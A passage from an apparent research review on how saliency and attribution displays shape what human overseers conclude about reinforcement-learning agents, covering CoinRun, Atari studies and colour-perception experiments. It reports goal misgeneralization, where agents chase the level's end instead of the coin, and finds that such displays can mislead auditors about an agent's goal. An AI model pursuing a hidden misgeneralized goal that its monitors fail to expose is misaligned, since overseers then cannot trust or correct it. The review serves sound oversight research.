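Buzzsaw failures rose 34-fold, while the other kinds did not increase. This is good evidence that the label "buzzsaw" was right and that the agent used the feature to stay alive. The edit for left-moving enemies was also specific, though failures from right-moving enemies rose eightfold, perhaps because enemies can change direction.

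In the last row, making the buzzsaws invisible raised the failure rate by about 32 percentage points, and the edit raised it by about 12, or 39 per cent as much. When the team repeated the edit, they could not raise this share beyond about 50 per cent without damaging the agent's other abilities. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the coloured feature did not cover, so an overseer who saw no buzzsaw colour in a frame could not safely conclude that the agent had missed the saw.

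The edit also does not test whether the sign is correct. The edited layer feeds the policy as well as the value function, so an agent that cannot detect buzzsaws will hit more of them whether they had been raising or lowering its value estimate. To test the bad-news panel, one would have to remove a buzzsaw from a frame and check whether the value estimate goes up.

### Odd signs and disagreement between experts

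The sign of an attribution needed such a test because it sometimes contradicted the team's expectations. Coins usually had positive attribution and enemies negative, but in the main example the buzzsaw feature was positive at one spot and negative right beside it. The team's best guess was that correlated inputs caused this, such as the coins and long walls that both appear at the end of every level. They advised some care in interpreting attributions.

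The team also measured, somewhat informally, how closely two experts agree about such a display. They trained two agents at each of seven training sizes, from 100 to 100,000 levels. For each agent, two of the researchers independently scored eight features by how consistently the feature picked out the same objects and whether its attributions made sense. The table gives the percentage of features they judged interpretable at four of the seven sizes.

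| Training levels | First agent, researcher 1 | First agent, researcher 2 | Second agent, researcher 1 | Second agent, researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.5 | 8.75 | 15 | 3.75 |
| 1,000 | 11.25 | 10 | 15 | 21.25 |
| 10,000 | 90 | 56.25 | 53.75 | 72.5 |
| 100,000 | 91.25 | 70 | 96.25 | 77.5 |

Both researchers gave much higher scores to agents with varied training, and those agents also did better on new levels. But the researchers often disagreed about individual agents. One accepted the equivalent of four out of eight features for the first agent trained on 100 levels, while the other accepted less than one. Their scores differed by an average of 17 percentage points across all 14 agents, and neither was consistently stricter. Both had worked on the interface, so newcomers would probably agree even less. The team called the process "subjective and noisy", and added that the scorers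 could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on and had stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear.

Agreement would not have made the scores accurate either, because a feature got credit when its attributions made sense to a person, as a coin in the panel of positive attributions does.

### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on ordinary CoinRun levels and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and found that agents learned to go for the coin anywhere in a level if its position had varied within the last 20 per cent of the level during training. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random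 in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

Such a test needs a comparison, because an agent running right will often hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), another replication, the standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it avoided monsters and lava better. An overseer who watched a dozen of these episodes would usually see the agent collect the coin, and might well conclude that it was trying to collect it.

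Langosco and colleagues also tested the value function. They compared its average output on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Then they made the end wall permeable. The value was highest just in front of the wall, so an agent that followed its value estimates would have stopped there, but this agent went through all 114 times it reached the wall. The value function had learned to give high values near the wall and the policy had learned to move right, and neither had learned to target the coin. A real agent's policy can therefore conflict with its value function, as theory allows.

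Langosco and colleagues made saliency maps showing the gradient of the agent's value estimate with respect to each pixel, with blue for pixels that raised the estimate and red for those that lowered it. The signs were often hard to understand, and buzzsaws sometimes appeared as positive, so they ignored the signs and used only the size of the gradient. The end wall was highlighted at least as strongly as the coin. They concluded that the wall seemed more important, but that the maps alone could not rule out some role for the coin.

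### Would the good-news panel have misled an auditor?

The 2020 team made no explicit claim about their agent's goal, but some frames in their public interface show the coin in the panel for positive attribution ("good news"). In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a forum post about the moved-coin project, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) reported that the same published agent ignored a moved coin when they ran it on their test levels. An auditor who took the coin's positive attribution as evidence of the agent's goal would probably have named the wrong goal.

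The panel may have been accurate. A visible coin meant the end of the level was near, so a value function could reasonably respond to it. The error is to infer from the coin raising the value estimate that the agent will go to the coin. That inference assumes that the estimate would rise in the same way without the wall, and that the policy follows the estimate. Langosco and colleagues found that neither assumption held for their agents.

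The 2020 material contained clues. The researchers had pointed out that coins and long walls always appear together. Their visualisation of the coin feature showed that it also responded strongly to a white speed square, which meant that the character was moving right at full speed, but the label "coin" omitted this. The team had also proposed that interpretable features tend to form only for things that vary in training. They called this highly unproven, but since the coin was always at the end of the level in training, it gave a reason to doubt that the network had a concept of a coin clearly separate from the end.

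A lead researcher on the interface replied under the forum post, agreeing that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level. The researcher also pointed out a flaw in the test of the published agent. The team had trained it on the original CoinRun, but the test levels came from a later version without the speed squares, so the frames differed from the training levels in more than the coin's position. This does not affect the main result, because Langosco and colleagues trained their own agents on the later version.

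The flaw matters more for another part of the post, where jbkjr and Langosco applied the 2020 tools to levels with a moved coin. The coin generally lost its positive attribution, and several features mixed coins with buzzsaws or coloured ground. The reply gave several possible reasons. The grouping step had selected new features from unfamiliar frames, so the old coin feature might still have had some attribution without making the list. If its attribution had really dropped, either the early layers were detecting the coin less strongly or the later layers were using it less. Because the example images show only the strongest activations, coins can appear in most of them even if the feature gives coins little weight. Even on the right test levels, experts could therefore interpret the display in several ways, although the agent's behaviour was easy to interpret.

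*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) bases its definition of intention on this kind of test, in which observers infer what an agent intends by changing the environment and seeing how its behaviour adapts. Under this definition, the agent trained with varied coin positions intends to get the coin, because it stops travelling to the end when the coin is right in front of it.

### Claims from maps of Atari agents

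The CoinRun team tested part of their interpretation. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that such testing was rare. In 11 of the 90 papers on agents they searched, they found 46 claims that used saliency maps as evidence. In all 46, researchers took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only 3 claims came with more direct experimental evidence.

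Tests largely supported those three claims. Maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so the researchers added a pellet next to the route, and the agent left it uneaten. They also inverted the formation of ships in Space Invaders, and the agent kept shooting from the left. The third claim was that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest had not learned to surface for oxygen, and further runs showed that it mostly died of suffocation. But researchers may prefer to test the claims they are surest of, so three successes are weak evidence about the other 43.

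Atrey and colleagues also argued that some claims could not be falsified. Their example is the claim that a diver in Seaquest was "misunderstood as an enemy" by the agent. Another claim in the survey was that a racing agent celebrated before it reached its target. The criticism is fair to the claims as worded, but some of them imply predictions that can be tested. If the agent mistakes divers for enemies, it should react to a diver as it does to an enemy in the same place. Atrey and colleagues recommend that each claim state which object is salient, what the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour should result.

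They tested three claims of this form by changing the state of the game, so that every frame was still one the game could produce. They trained agents on Breakout and Amidar, used three kinds of saliency map, and measured the brightness of the map around an object, so the tests provide no evidence about signs.

In Breakout, a ball knocks out bricks, and a popular account is that agents learn to dig a tunnel through them and aim at it. The tunnel was bright on the saliency map. Shifting the bricks left made it fainter, shifting them right made it brighter, and mirroring the whole scene did not restore the original pattern. This is evidence against the agent having a general concept of a tunnel, which should have kept the tunnel about as bright wherever it was. It is weaker evidence about whether the agent aims at the tunnel, because the test compared saliency maps, not where the agent sent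 the ball.

In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent collected less reward in every case, and the irregular changes reduced its reward most. So the agent did use the score, as the maps had suggested. But the brightness of the score hardly changed, however badly the agent played. For one kind of map, the correlation between the change in brightness and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27. The maps showed almost nothing about how the agent used the score or when its play would break down.

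The third claim came from an impression that enemies in Amidar grow brighter on the maps as they approach, as if the agent were watching out for them. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, one kind of map showed a weak tendency like this for all five enemies, with correlations between brightness and distance from −0.19 to −0.32. When Atrey and colleagues changed the enemies' positions, the correlations scattered around zero, from −0.13 to 0.13, so distance was not the cause of the earlier pattern.

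Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but unreliable for confirming them. The game of Pong illustrates both points. One untested claim in the survey, made in 2017, was that a Pong agent had become too dependent on its particular opponent. In 2024, *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, reported a very similar problem in other agents. These agents' importance maps highlighted both paddles and the ball, which seems sensible, but the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their vertical positions have a correlation above 0.99. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it went on playing, agents that had played well dropped to the level of random play.

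The maps correctly highlighted the opponent, but they did not show that the agents could not play without it. Delfosse and colleagues discovered the problem by using a different kind of agent, whose decisions follow a readable tree of rules. The rules compared the heights of the two paddles and made little use of the ball.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Shortcuts like this one seem to be common. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) simplified a range of Atari games and found that agents' scores dropped sharply on the easier versions, while people coped with the changes. Experts still draw conclusions about CoinRun agents from saliency maps. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares five agents and links diffuse attention to lower performance. Many other differences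 among so few agents could explain that pattern.

The most encouraging follow-up is *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), who designed their method partly in response to Atrey and colleagues. They added up the saliency within each object and averaged it over 50 frames, instead of inspecting single maps. In Breakout, agents trained with DQN or QR-DQN had about 60 per cent of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20 per cent for agents trained with A2C or PPO. The difference also appeared with three other saliency methods. When Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks, the scores of the DQN and QR-DQN agents collapsed, while those of the A2C and PPO agents barely changed. Changing the colour of the score display or the wall, which had little saliency for any of the agents, had no measurable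 effect.

Beylier and colleagues got a similar result in a version of Pong with two balls. When an agent could reach only one of them, it usually went for the ball with more saliency, even after the balls swapped colours. These results show that saliency can predict which changes will disrupt an agent and which object it will pursue, at least when researchers total it by object and compare groups of agents. They do not support signed displays in particular, because the saliency maps for these games were made with a setting that passes only positive contributions back through the network.

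*Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (2026) reported a less favourable result on CoinRun. It changed the game so that the causes of lost reward were known. In one version, coins were sometimes poisonous but looked the same, and in the other, wind cut some jumps short. The attributions were for moments in an episode rather than objects in a frame. SHAP and LIME (which estimates importance from many altered copies of the input) both ranked harmless moments above those that caused the loss.

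Interventions can also reveal when a correct sign would mislead. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied an agent for Crafter, a simple two-dimensional relative of Minecraft that rewards each achievement only once per episode. They changed one part of the game state at a time and recorded how the agent's value estimate changed. Giving the agent the inventory from late in a game lowered the estimate in both early and late scenes for 89.1 per cent of the pairs they tried, probably because a full inventory means few rewards are left to collect. A signed display with an empty inventory as the baseline would therefore usually give the agent's tools a negative sign, although the agent needs them to make progress. A tool's effect also depends on context. In 95.61 per cent of the states tested, the value was highest when a diamond was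 in view and the agent had the iron pickaxe needed to mine it.

For language-model agents, a judge usually reads a transcript and names the cause of a failure. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that such claims need an intervention too. A researcher should stop the agent partway through its task, change only the history it sees, and let it continue. The researcher should first check that an unchanged restart reproduces the original run, because otherwise something other than the changed history may have altered the behaviour. In one such check, all 24 restarts matched the live run once Pakhomov and Nijkamp had restored the position of the random-number generator.

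## Perception experiments on colour, sign and side-by-side panels

An overseer can misread an attribution whose size and sign are correct, because people have expectations about colour and layout that a legend does not remove. Data visualization researchers have measured these expectations using maps of invented data and simple charts. None of their experiments used saliency maps, so applying their results to agents is an inference.

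### Dark, solid and vivid colours

Most people who see a coloured map without a legend assume that darker colours stand for larger quantities. This dark-is-more bias affects them even when there is a legend. Schloss, Gramazio and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping Color to Meaning in Colormap Data Visualizations*, showed 30 people grids of coloured cells that supposedly recorded sightings of alien animals. Participants pressed a key to indicate whether there were more sightings early or late in the day. The dark end of the legend meant "greater" on half of the trials and the light end did on the rest, so participants had to read the legend each time. They answered correctly 97 per cent of the time, so their speed was the more useful measure.

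People were faster when dark meant more with three of the four main colour scales, on both white and black backgrounds. With the fourth, a plain grey scale, people had a strong dark-is-more bias on white, but there was no reliable difference on black.

Schloss and colleagues suspected that people also expect areas that look more solid to hold more of whatever the map measures, which they call the opaque-is-more bias. It applies when a scale fades into the background, as a grey scale does on black, where the dark cells look transparent and the light ones look solid. The two biases agree on a light background but conflict on a dark one. To test this, the researchers showed another 30 people scales that ran in a straight line between two of black, white and blue, on backgrounds of all three colours.

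| Scale and background | Legend that people read faster | Effect size (partial η²) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale fades into a light background | Dark means more | 0.59 |
| Scale fades into a dark background | Light means more | 0.42 |
| Scale does not fade into the background | Dark means more | 0.34 |

Partial η² is the share of the variation in response times that a factor explains, after excluding the variation explained by the other factors. These values are large, but they mostly reflect how consistently people were faster, so the time saved could still be only a fraction of a second.

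A colour can look solid without differing in lightness from the background. In *Understanding the opaque-is-more bias and saturated-is-more bias*, Schoenlein, Sidibe and Schloss (2026) tested colour scales that ran from grey to a blue or green of equal lightness, without a legend. On a grey background, where the vivid end looked solid, the odds that people took the solid side to mean "more" were about 14 to 1. On a vivid background, where grey looked solid, the odds fell to about 2 to 1. The 14 to 1 estimate has a very wide margin of error, but a second sample of 88 people gave similar results. The lower odds on the vivid background suggest that people also expect vivid colours to mean "more".

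A saliency overlay could mislead on dark game screens, which are common. Suppose the software draws weak attributions in white and strong ones in dark red over a nearly black frame. If the results for charts carry over, the overseer's two expectations, that darker colours mean larger values and that more opaque colours do, will conflict, and the pale, weak attributions may look like the important ones. A scale that blends into the dark frame at its weak end and brightens with strength should be easier to read there. For charts that must work on any background, Schloss and colleagues recommend darker colours for larger values and a scale that does not appear to vary in opacity. An overlay can hardly follow that advice, because it has to be partly transparent to keep the game visible, but a panel separate from the frame could.

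The theory does not yet predict every case. In *Effects of data distribution and granularity on color semantics*, Zimnicki, Tseng and colleagues (2023) tested 1,723 people on ten colour scales without legends. With single-hue blue and red scales, people took darker colours to mean more on both black and white backgrounds. With two popular multi-hue scales, viridis and plasma, the background changed their answers in ways the opacity account had not predicted. For a group of five scales that included grey, the preference for dark fell to chance when the map was smooth and mostly dark. Many saliency maps are smooth and mostly near zero, so this condition may resemble them most closely.

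Shape also affects how people read colour. Zimnicki and colleagues describe earlier work in which people expected a hotspot, a patch surrounded by rings of changing colour, to mark a high value. When the hotspot was light, people usually still followed the dark-is-more bias, but a very conspicuous light hotspot could reverse it. This suggests that a bright blob on a saliency map may look like a strong attribution regardless of the legend.

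### Reading a diverging colour map

To interpret the two hues of a diverging colour map, a reader has to recognise the neutral colour as zero. *Good Colour Maps* (2015) stresses that software must tie the reference value in the data to the central colour. In the earlier example, with +0.15 for the coin, −0.08 for the enemy and +0.03 for the wall, the neutral colour falls at +0.035 if the software stretches the colours from the lowest value to the highest. Every empty part of the frame, with an attribution of zero, then appears about 30 per cent of the way towards the full negative colour. The wall also gets a trace of the negative hue, although it raised the estimate.

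*Good Colour Maps* shows that viewers can also see a false line at the centre of the common blue-white-red map, where lightness stops rising and abruptly starts to fall. Smoothing this change in lightness removes the line. On a signed saliency map, viewers could mistake such a line for a real boundary between evidence for and against, though this is again an inference from other kinds of data.

On a signed map, "more" can mean a higher value or a larger effect. An attribution of −0.08 is lower than one of +0.03 but has a larger effect. The experiments on dark, solid and vivid colours all used scales that run in one direction, and Zimnicki and colleagues explicitly excluded diverging ones. But the results suggest that if one end of a diverging map is darker or more vivid than the other, values of that sign will look stronger. *Good Colour Maps* recommends making the two ends equally vivid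 and, for maps like blue-white-red, equally light.

Matching the two ends of a colour scale in lightness and vividness may not make it neutral. In one of the 2026 experiments, Schoenlein and colleagues used a green-to-blue scale matched in this way. On a grey background, where neither end should have looked more solid, people took green to mean "more" with odds of about 6 to 1. The margin of error was again wide, and the researchers had no firm explanation. If the effect is real and extends to saliency maps, a green-and-blue display would bias the overseer towards one sign before they had read the legend.

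There is less evidence about which hue people take as "bad". *Affective Color Scales for Colormap Data Visualizations* (2025) had people rate how strongly whole maps suggested "positive", "negative", "calm" or "startling", which is a different task from deciding which of a map's two hues means bad news. *Unifying Effects of Direct and Relational Associations for Visual Communication* (Schoenlein, Campos and colleagues, 2022) offers more indirect evidence. It asked people to interpret maps of sunshine, shade, wildfire, ocean water and glacial ice, and found that the colours people associated with each subject influenced their answers independently of the dark-is-more bias. An overseer who associates red with danger will therefore probably read red as bad even on a display that uses it for positive attributions, as some attribution software does, though these experiments did not test this.

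### Judging amounts, and comparisons with single-hue maps

Whether a diverging map is better than a single-hue one depends on the task. Schloss and colleagues summarise two relevant experiments. Liu and Heer found that people judged the distances between colours best on multi-hue scales that become steadily lighter or darker, and worse on single-hue scales and on multi-hue scales whose lightness goes both up and down, as in a blue-white-red map. Reda, Nalawade and Ansah-Koi reported that diverging scales of this kind might be best for seeing spatial patterns. These results suggest that a diverging saliency map may help an overseer find the marked objects but still be poor for judging that the enemy counts about half as much as the coin.

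Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Scalar and Spherical Colormaps*, asked participants to look at coloured tubes in three-dimensional brain images and move a slider to the average colour. The three best scales included coolwarm, a two-hue diverging scale that resembles the usual signed map, but not a second diverging scale or plain greyscale. More than half of the answers were too high, whatever the true average was. These results cover only part of what a signed display requires, because the brain data ran from 0.2 to 1 and participants did not have to tell positive from negative.

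Most of this research also provides little evidence about people with colour-vision deficiency. Across their four experiments, Schoenlein, Sidibe and Schloss excluded 35 of about 330 recruits for atypical colour vision. *Science in a Blink* (2024), which compared a blue-red scale with greyscale and two other scales, deliberately included such viewers among its 150 participants. The most common deficiencies make red and green hard to tell apart, so some overseers could be completely unable to see the sign in the red-and-green maps that Captum draws. A split display should avoid this problem because the panel shows the sign. But the CoinRun interface used hue to show the kind of object, so someone who could not distinguish its colours might still confuse a coin with an enemy.

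### Overlaid, side by side or already subtracted

Gleicher, Albers and colleagues (2011), in *Visual Comparison for Information Visualization*, sorted designs for comparing data into three basic kinds, which put two pictures side by side, lay one over the other, or draw a computed relationship between them, such as the difference. By analogy, a split display is a side-by-side design, and two translucent layers, one for each sign, would be an overlay. A single signed map is closer to a computed difference because it shows only the net attribution at each spot.

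*Comparative Layouts Revisited* (L'Yi, Jo and Seo, 2020) reviewed 127 papers that used comparative layouts, 15 of which compared layouts in quantitative user studies. Side-by-side layouts were the most common. They leave both pictures intact, but viewers have to remember one while looking at the other, and in one study people often matched the wrong cells in two heatmaps. The problem with overlaying heatmaps was that the colours of the two cells blended. *VMC* (2024), a paper on a system for checking statistical models, notes that overlaying also blends opacity, which matters when opacity already carries information. Many saliency overlays use opacity this way.

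A chart that shows only the difference saves viewers from subtracting but hides the original values. In one study that L'Yi and colleagues describe, participants had trouble interpreting such a chart and rated it the least effective. They liked the difference much better when it appeared on top of the original bars.

The most informative experiments measured how large a difference had to be for people to see it. In *Face to Face*, Ondov, Jardine and colleagues (2018) showed people two small data sets in five layouts: overlaid, side by side, stacked one above the other, mirrored, or animated so that one chart changed into the other. In one task, participants usually saw the data for 1.5 seconds and then picked the item that had changed most. Each correct answer made the next trial a little harder, and each mistake made it easier by three times as much. The difficulty settles where a person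 is right 75 per cent of the time, so the researchers could compare layouts at equal accuracy. In a second task, participants chose the more similar of two pairs of bar charts.

In *The Perceptual Proxies of Visual Comparison*, Jardine, Ondov and colleagues (2020) used the same procedure for two other questions, with about 50 people each. They expected the mirrored layout to do well again, but the ranking of the layouts nearly reversed.

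| Task with charts | Best layout | Poorer layout | Similar question about signed attributions (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which item changed most? | Animated; overlaid was the best static layout | Stacked | Which object has the largest gap between its positive and negative contributions? |
| Which pair of charts is more similar? | Mirrored | Animated | Do both panels mark the same places? |
| Which chart has the higher average? | Stacked | Overlaid | Is positive or negative attribution stronger overall? |
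| Which chart has the wider range? | Stacked | Overlaid | In which panel do strengths vary more? |

Jardine and colleagues explain the pattern by what the viewer compares. Viewers can compare an item with its partner more easily when the two are close together, but comparing whole sets is easier when the sets are apart, so that each forms a visual unit. This explanation fits all four tasks reasonably well, though they devised it after seeing the results.

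### What a split display asks of the reader

The coin in the earlier example had contributions of +0.20 and −0.05. To work out its net effect from a split display, an overseer has to find the coin in the positive panel, remember its colour, find the same position in the negative panel, convert both colours to amounts and subtract. The experiments with charts suggest that people will do this badly. Ondov and colleagues note that people can hold at most about four simple visual features in mind, while a single CoinRun frame could have ten or so important points. In that interface, the overseer also had to match the two panels with a third picture, the game frame. Separate scales for the two panels would make the subtraction even harder.

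Other questions require no subtraction. An overseer who wants to know whether anything is lowering the value estimate can look at the negative panel alone. Separate panels may also work well for judging whether positive or negative attribution is stronger overall, if both use the same scale. The evidence for this is indirect because Jardine and colleagues tested bar lengths rather than colours, and their best layout was stacked, not side by side.

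Mirroring one of the two panels would be a poor way to use the symmetry result, because it would reverse left and right in that panel and could easily confuse someone watching a game where the agent travels to the right. Combining layouts seems more promising. L'Yi and colleagues cite user studies in which adding computed differences or highlighting to side-by-side charts improved performance. A split display could similarly show a cursor at the same position in both panels or add a third panel with the net attribution, though both ideas are extrapolations from charts.

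### Reading a map while doing something else

Overseers may have to watch several agents, or read messages while one agent works. Kim, Chinni and colleagues (2026) used the alien-animal task to study this kind of distraction in *Divided Attention Amplifies the Importance of Expectation-Aligned Visualization Design*. The analysis of their first experiment included 167 people, who each judged 80 blue maps on a white background without a time limit. About half also watched a stream of phone messages and pressed a key to "like" every message that mentioned a pet.

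The messages slowed correct answers by almost 0.4 seconds, on an average of about 2 seconds, and increased errors. They also made the direction of the colour scale matter more. In the fitted model, a typical distracted participant made about 4.4 errors per 100 answers when light meant more and 2.6 when dark meant more. Without the messages, the direction had no reliable effect on errors. People also expect the top of a legend to mean "greater", and distracted participants answered about 0.12 seconds faster when it did. The others answered 0.04 seconds faster, a difference that was not statistically reliable.

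In a second experiment, 117 people had 1.75 seconds to respond to each map. The distracting messages multiplied the odds of missing this deadline by about six. Distracted people missed fewer deadlines when the legend matched their expectations that dark means more and that "greater" is at the top. Violating one expectation removed this advantage, and violating both made little further difference. Answers given in time were more accurate with the expected legends, but the messages did not reliably increase this benefit.

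Kim and colleagues explain these results by modelling a decision as a race, in which evidence for each answer builds up until one answer reaches a threshold. In the second experiment, the messages and an unexpected legend each slowed the build-up for the correct answer. The darker side also seemed to start closer to the threshold in some cases, especially among distracted people. There is strong evidence that distraction does harm, but the evidence that it magnifies the harm from a badly chosen colour scale is weaker, because the key results only just reached statistical significance and appeared in different measures (errors, response times and missed deadlines).

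If the finding extends to saliency maps, tests in which overseers study one display with full attention will underestimate the harm from confusing colours. The size of that harm is uncertain. Practice might reduce it, because an overseer's legend would normally stay the same from one frame to the next. But comparing two panels of signed attributions while an agent keeps moving is much harder than deciding which half of one map has more of something, and this might increase the harm.

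## Experiments that draw the same saliency scores in different ways

The perception experiments used invented data and plain charts. Other researchers have studied saliency displays directly. They kept the scores fixed and changed only how the software drew them, so any difference in what people concluded came from the drawing. Some drawing errors are large enough to find with simple arithmetic.

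### Scaling and centring

A split display that scales each panel to its own maximum misleads most when the strongest positive and negative scores differ greatly in size. Suppose the strongest positive score in a frame is +0.15, for a coin, and the strongest negative score is −0.01, for an enemy. Both appear at full strength, although the coin contributed 15 times as much. With one scale for both panels, the enemy would appear at about 7 per cent of full strength (0.01 ÷ 0.15).

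Stretching a diverging colour map from the lowest value to the highest is also more harmful when scores are lopsided, because it moves the neutral colour further from zero. *Visualizing Results*, a guide to the open-source attribution library Zennit, shows ripples with values from −0.5 to 1.0 that look mostly negative when drawn this way in blue, white and red. The table shows three ways of scaling the scores for the coin, the enemy and an added wall at +0.03.

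| Score | Each panel scaled to its own maximum | One symmetric scale | Colours stretched from −0.01 to +0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, +0.15 | 1.00, positive | 1.00, positive | 1.00, positive |
| Wall, +0.03 | 0.20, positive | 0.20, positive | 0.50, negative |
| Empty background, 0 | blank | blank | 0.88, negative |
| Enemy, −0.01 | 1.00, negative | 0.07, negative | 1.00, negative |

With the stretched scale, nearly the whole frame looks like strong evidence against a high value, and the wall appears with the wrong sign. Zennit recommends a symmetric scale for signed attributions because it keeps zero at the neutral colour and makes the two hues comparable, but users have to switch it on. By default, the library stretches the range and uses a blue-white-red scale, which causes this error whenever the scores are lopsided.

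The symmetric option also scales each image by its own maximum, which could mislead someone watching an agent move. If the coin leaves the screen and the enemy's −0.01 becomes the strongest score in the frame, the display shows the enemy at 100 per cent of full strength instead of 7, even though its score stays the same. One fixed scale for the whole episode would prevent this, but many frames would look faint.

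### Clipping

In *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) start from the principle that a feature with twice the attribution should look twice as bright. But they scale positive and negative attributions separately, which breaks the principle whenever someone compares the two signs. They also show that a strictly proportional picture hides most of the attribution. Their main example is a photograph that a network classified as a fireboat. The picture of the positive attributions showed little more than the 500 strongest of about a million pixels, and those 500 held only 7.7 per cent of the total attribution. It marked the water jets on the left but not the jets on the right or the structure of the boat. Across 63 images and three attribution methods, about 150,000 pixels would have to be visible to show 80 per cent of the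 attribution.

The cause is the wide range of the scores. In the fireboat picture, the strongest pixels, which together hold 75 per cent of the positive attribution, include some with only one twenty-fifth of the maximum score. On a brightness scale that ends at 255, these weaker pixels get a value of about 10 and look black. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore clip the scores, so that every pixel above the 99th percentile gets full brightness. This reduces the ratio between the maximum score and the weaker pixels' scores from 25 to 5, which raises those pixels to a visible brightness of about 50.

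Clipping improves coverage, the share of important features that people can see, but it hides differences among the strongest scores. That may do little harm in a photograph of a fireboat, but in a game frame of 64 by 64 pixels, the top 1 per cent is only 41 pixels, which might be all of the coin and the enemy. If the coin has a score of +0.15 and the enemy −0.08, clipping both signs at 0.08 makes them look equally strong, and the overseer can no longer see which matters more.

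### When to hide negative scores

Negative attributions often lay right beside positive ones on the same feature, probably because the network detects edges and the two signs fall on either side of an edge. Occasionally a whole feature was negative, meaning that it counted against the predicted class. Sundararajan and colleagues think the edge effects are redundant and burden the viewer, but that features that count against a class are worth showing. Because it is hard to know in advance which of the two will appear, they advise showing experts both signs at first and hiding the negative attributions if they are mostly redundant.

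This advice suits a classifier examined one image at a time, but it is riskier for an agent. Even if a hundred ordinary frames show only edge effects, a rare hazard could still receive negative scores because it really lowers the agent's value estimate. The edge explanation might also apply to the CoinRun buzzsaws, which had positive and negative attributions side by side, although the CoinRun researchers suspected correlated inputs.

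### What five ophthalmologists preferred

Sundararajan and colleagues tested their designs with five ophthalmologists and a network that detects diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina. A doctor first graded a photograph, then saw two drawings of the same attributions side by side and chose the one that better supported the evaluation. Two of the doctors judged each photograph.

On 87 photographs, the doctors chose between a proportional map and one clipped at the 95th percentile, with everything below the 30th percentile set to zero. They preferred the proportional map by about two to one. The clipped map more often highlighted irrelevant features, while the proportional map more often missed important ones. On another 51 photographs, they preferred outlines around the main regions to the clipped map, again by about two to one. When they rejected the outlines, they said in 31 of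 36 cases that something important was missing. No one compared outlines with the proportional map directly.

The experiment measured preference, not accuracy, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge. They had no correct answer for what a good map should show, and they did not study how accurate doctors are when using the maps. This matters for oversight because a map that marks something medically irrelevant may reveal a fault in the network. One of the clipped maps highlighted a notch in the photograph, which is not a sign of disease. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to use the notch because one make of camera supplied many of the diseased cases. A doctor who wants help with a diagnosis could reasonably dislike such a map, but an auditor would need to see it.

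### Heatmaps, contours and masks

*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) compared three ways to draw the same unsigned map. A heatmap colours every point, contour lines join points of equal saliency, and a binary mask shows only the regions above a threshold. The maps came from applying Grad-CAM, which produces coarse, blurry regions, to a standard image classifier. Each of 90 people completed 60 trials with only one type of drawing. In each trial they saw nine versions of one map, with different thresholds or colour ranges, and selected all those that captured a given object well.

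The type of drawing made little difference when the map fitted the object badly. As the fit improved, people accepted more versions, but the number rose faster for heatmaps and contours than for masks. Zhao and colleagues measured fit as the overlap between the object and the salient region, divided by the total area they cover together. In their model, raising this ratio by 0.1 added about 0.8 accepted versions out of nine for heatmaps, 0.9 for contours and 0.4 for masks. One map of a polar bear got six acceptances as a heatmap and three as a mask. The person with the heatmap seemed to tolerate a dim area across the bear's waist, which in the mask became a gap between two separate pieces.

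People also accepted more versions of maps that covered too much (3.6 on average) than of maps that covered too little (2.4). Similarly, if the colour on a saliency map of a game spreads from a coin to the wall behind it, an overseer may accept the map as highlighting the coin, even though the agent could be relying on the wall.

People judged only whether the colour matched the object, so none of these judgments was right or wrong about the network. But an overseer who trusts an agent more when its map fits a sensible object might trust it more after seeing a heatmap than after seeing a mask of the same scores. Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference in acceptance between heatmaps and contours, although people rated contours as more mentally demanding.

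### Three colour maps and 455 people

The largest test of colour maps on saliency displays used judgments with a right answer. Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, recruited 455 people through an online work platform. Each saw 16 images with saliency maps, decided whether the classifier's prediction was correct, and rated their confidence, effort and how efficiently they could work. Each person saw maps from only one of three methods, Grad-CAM, LIME or LRP (which passes the output back through the network layer by layer). The colours were blue-white-red, the similar coolwarm scale, or cividis, which runs from dark blue to yellow and was designed for people with colour-vision deficiency.

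Average accuracy was 51.4 per cent, barely better than tossing a coin. Recall was 0.696 and specificity 0.332. If "correct" counts as the positive answer, these figures mean the following:

| | People judged it correct | People judged it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction was correct | 69.6% | 30.4% |
| Prediction was wrong | 66.8% | 33.2% |

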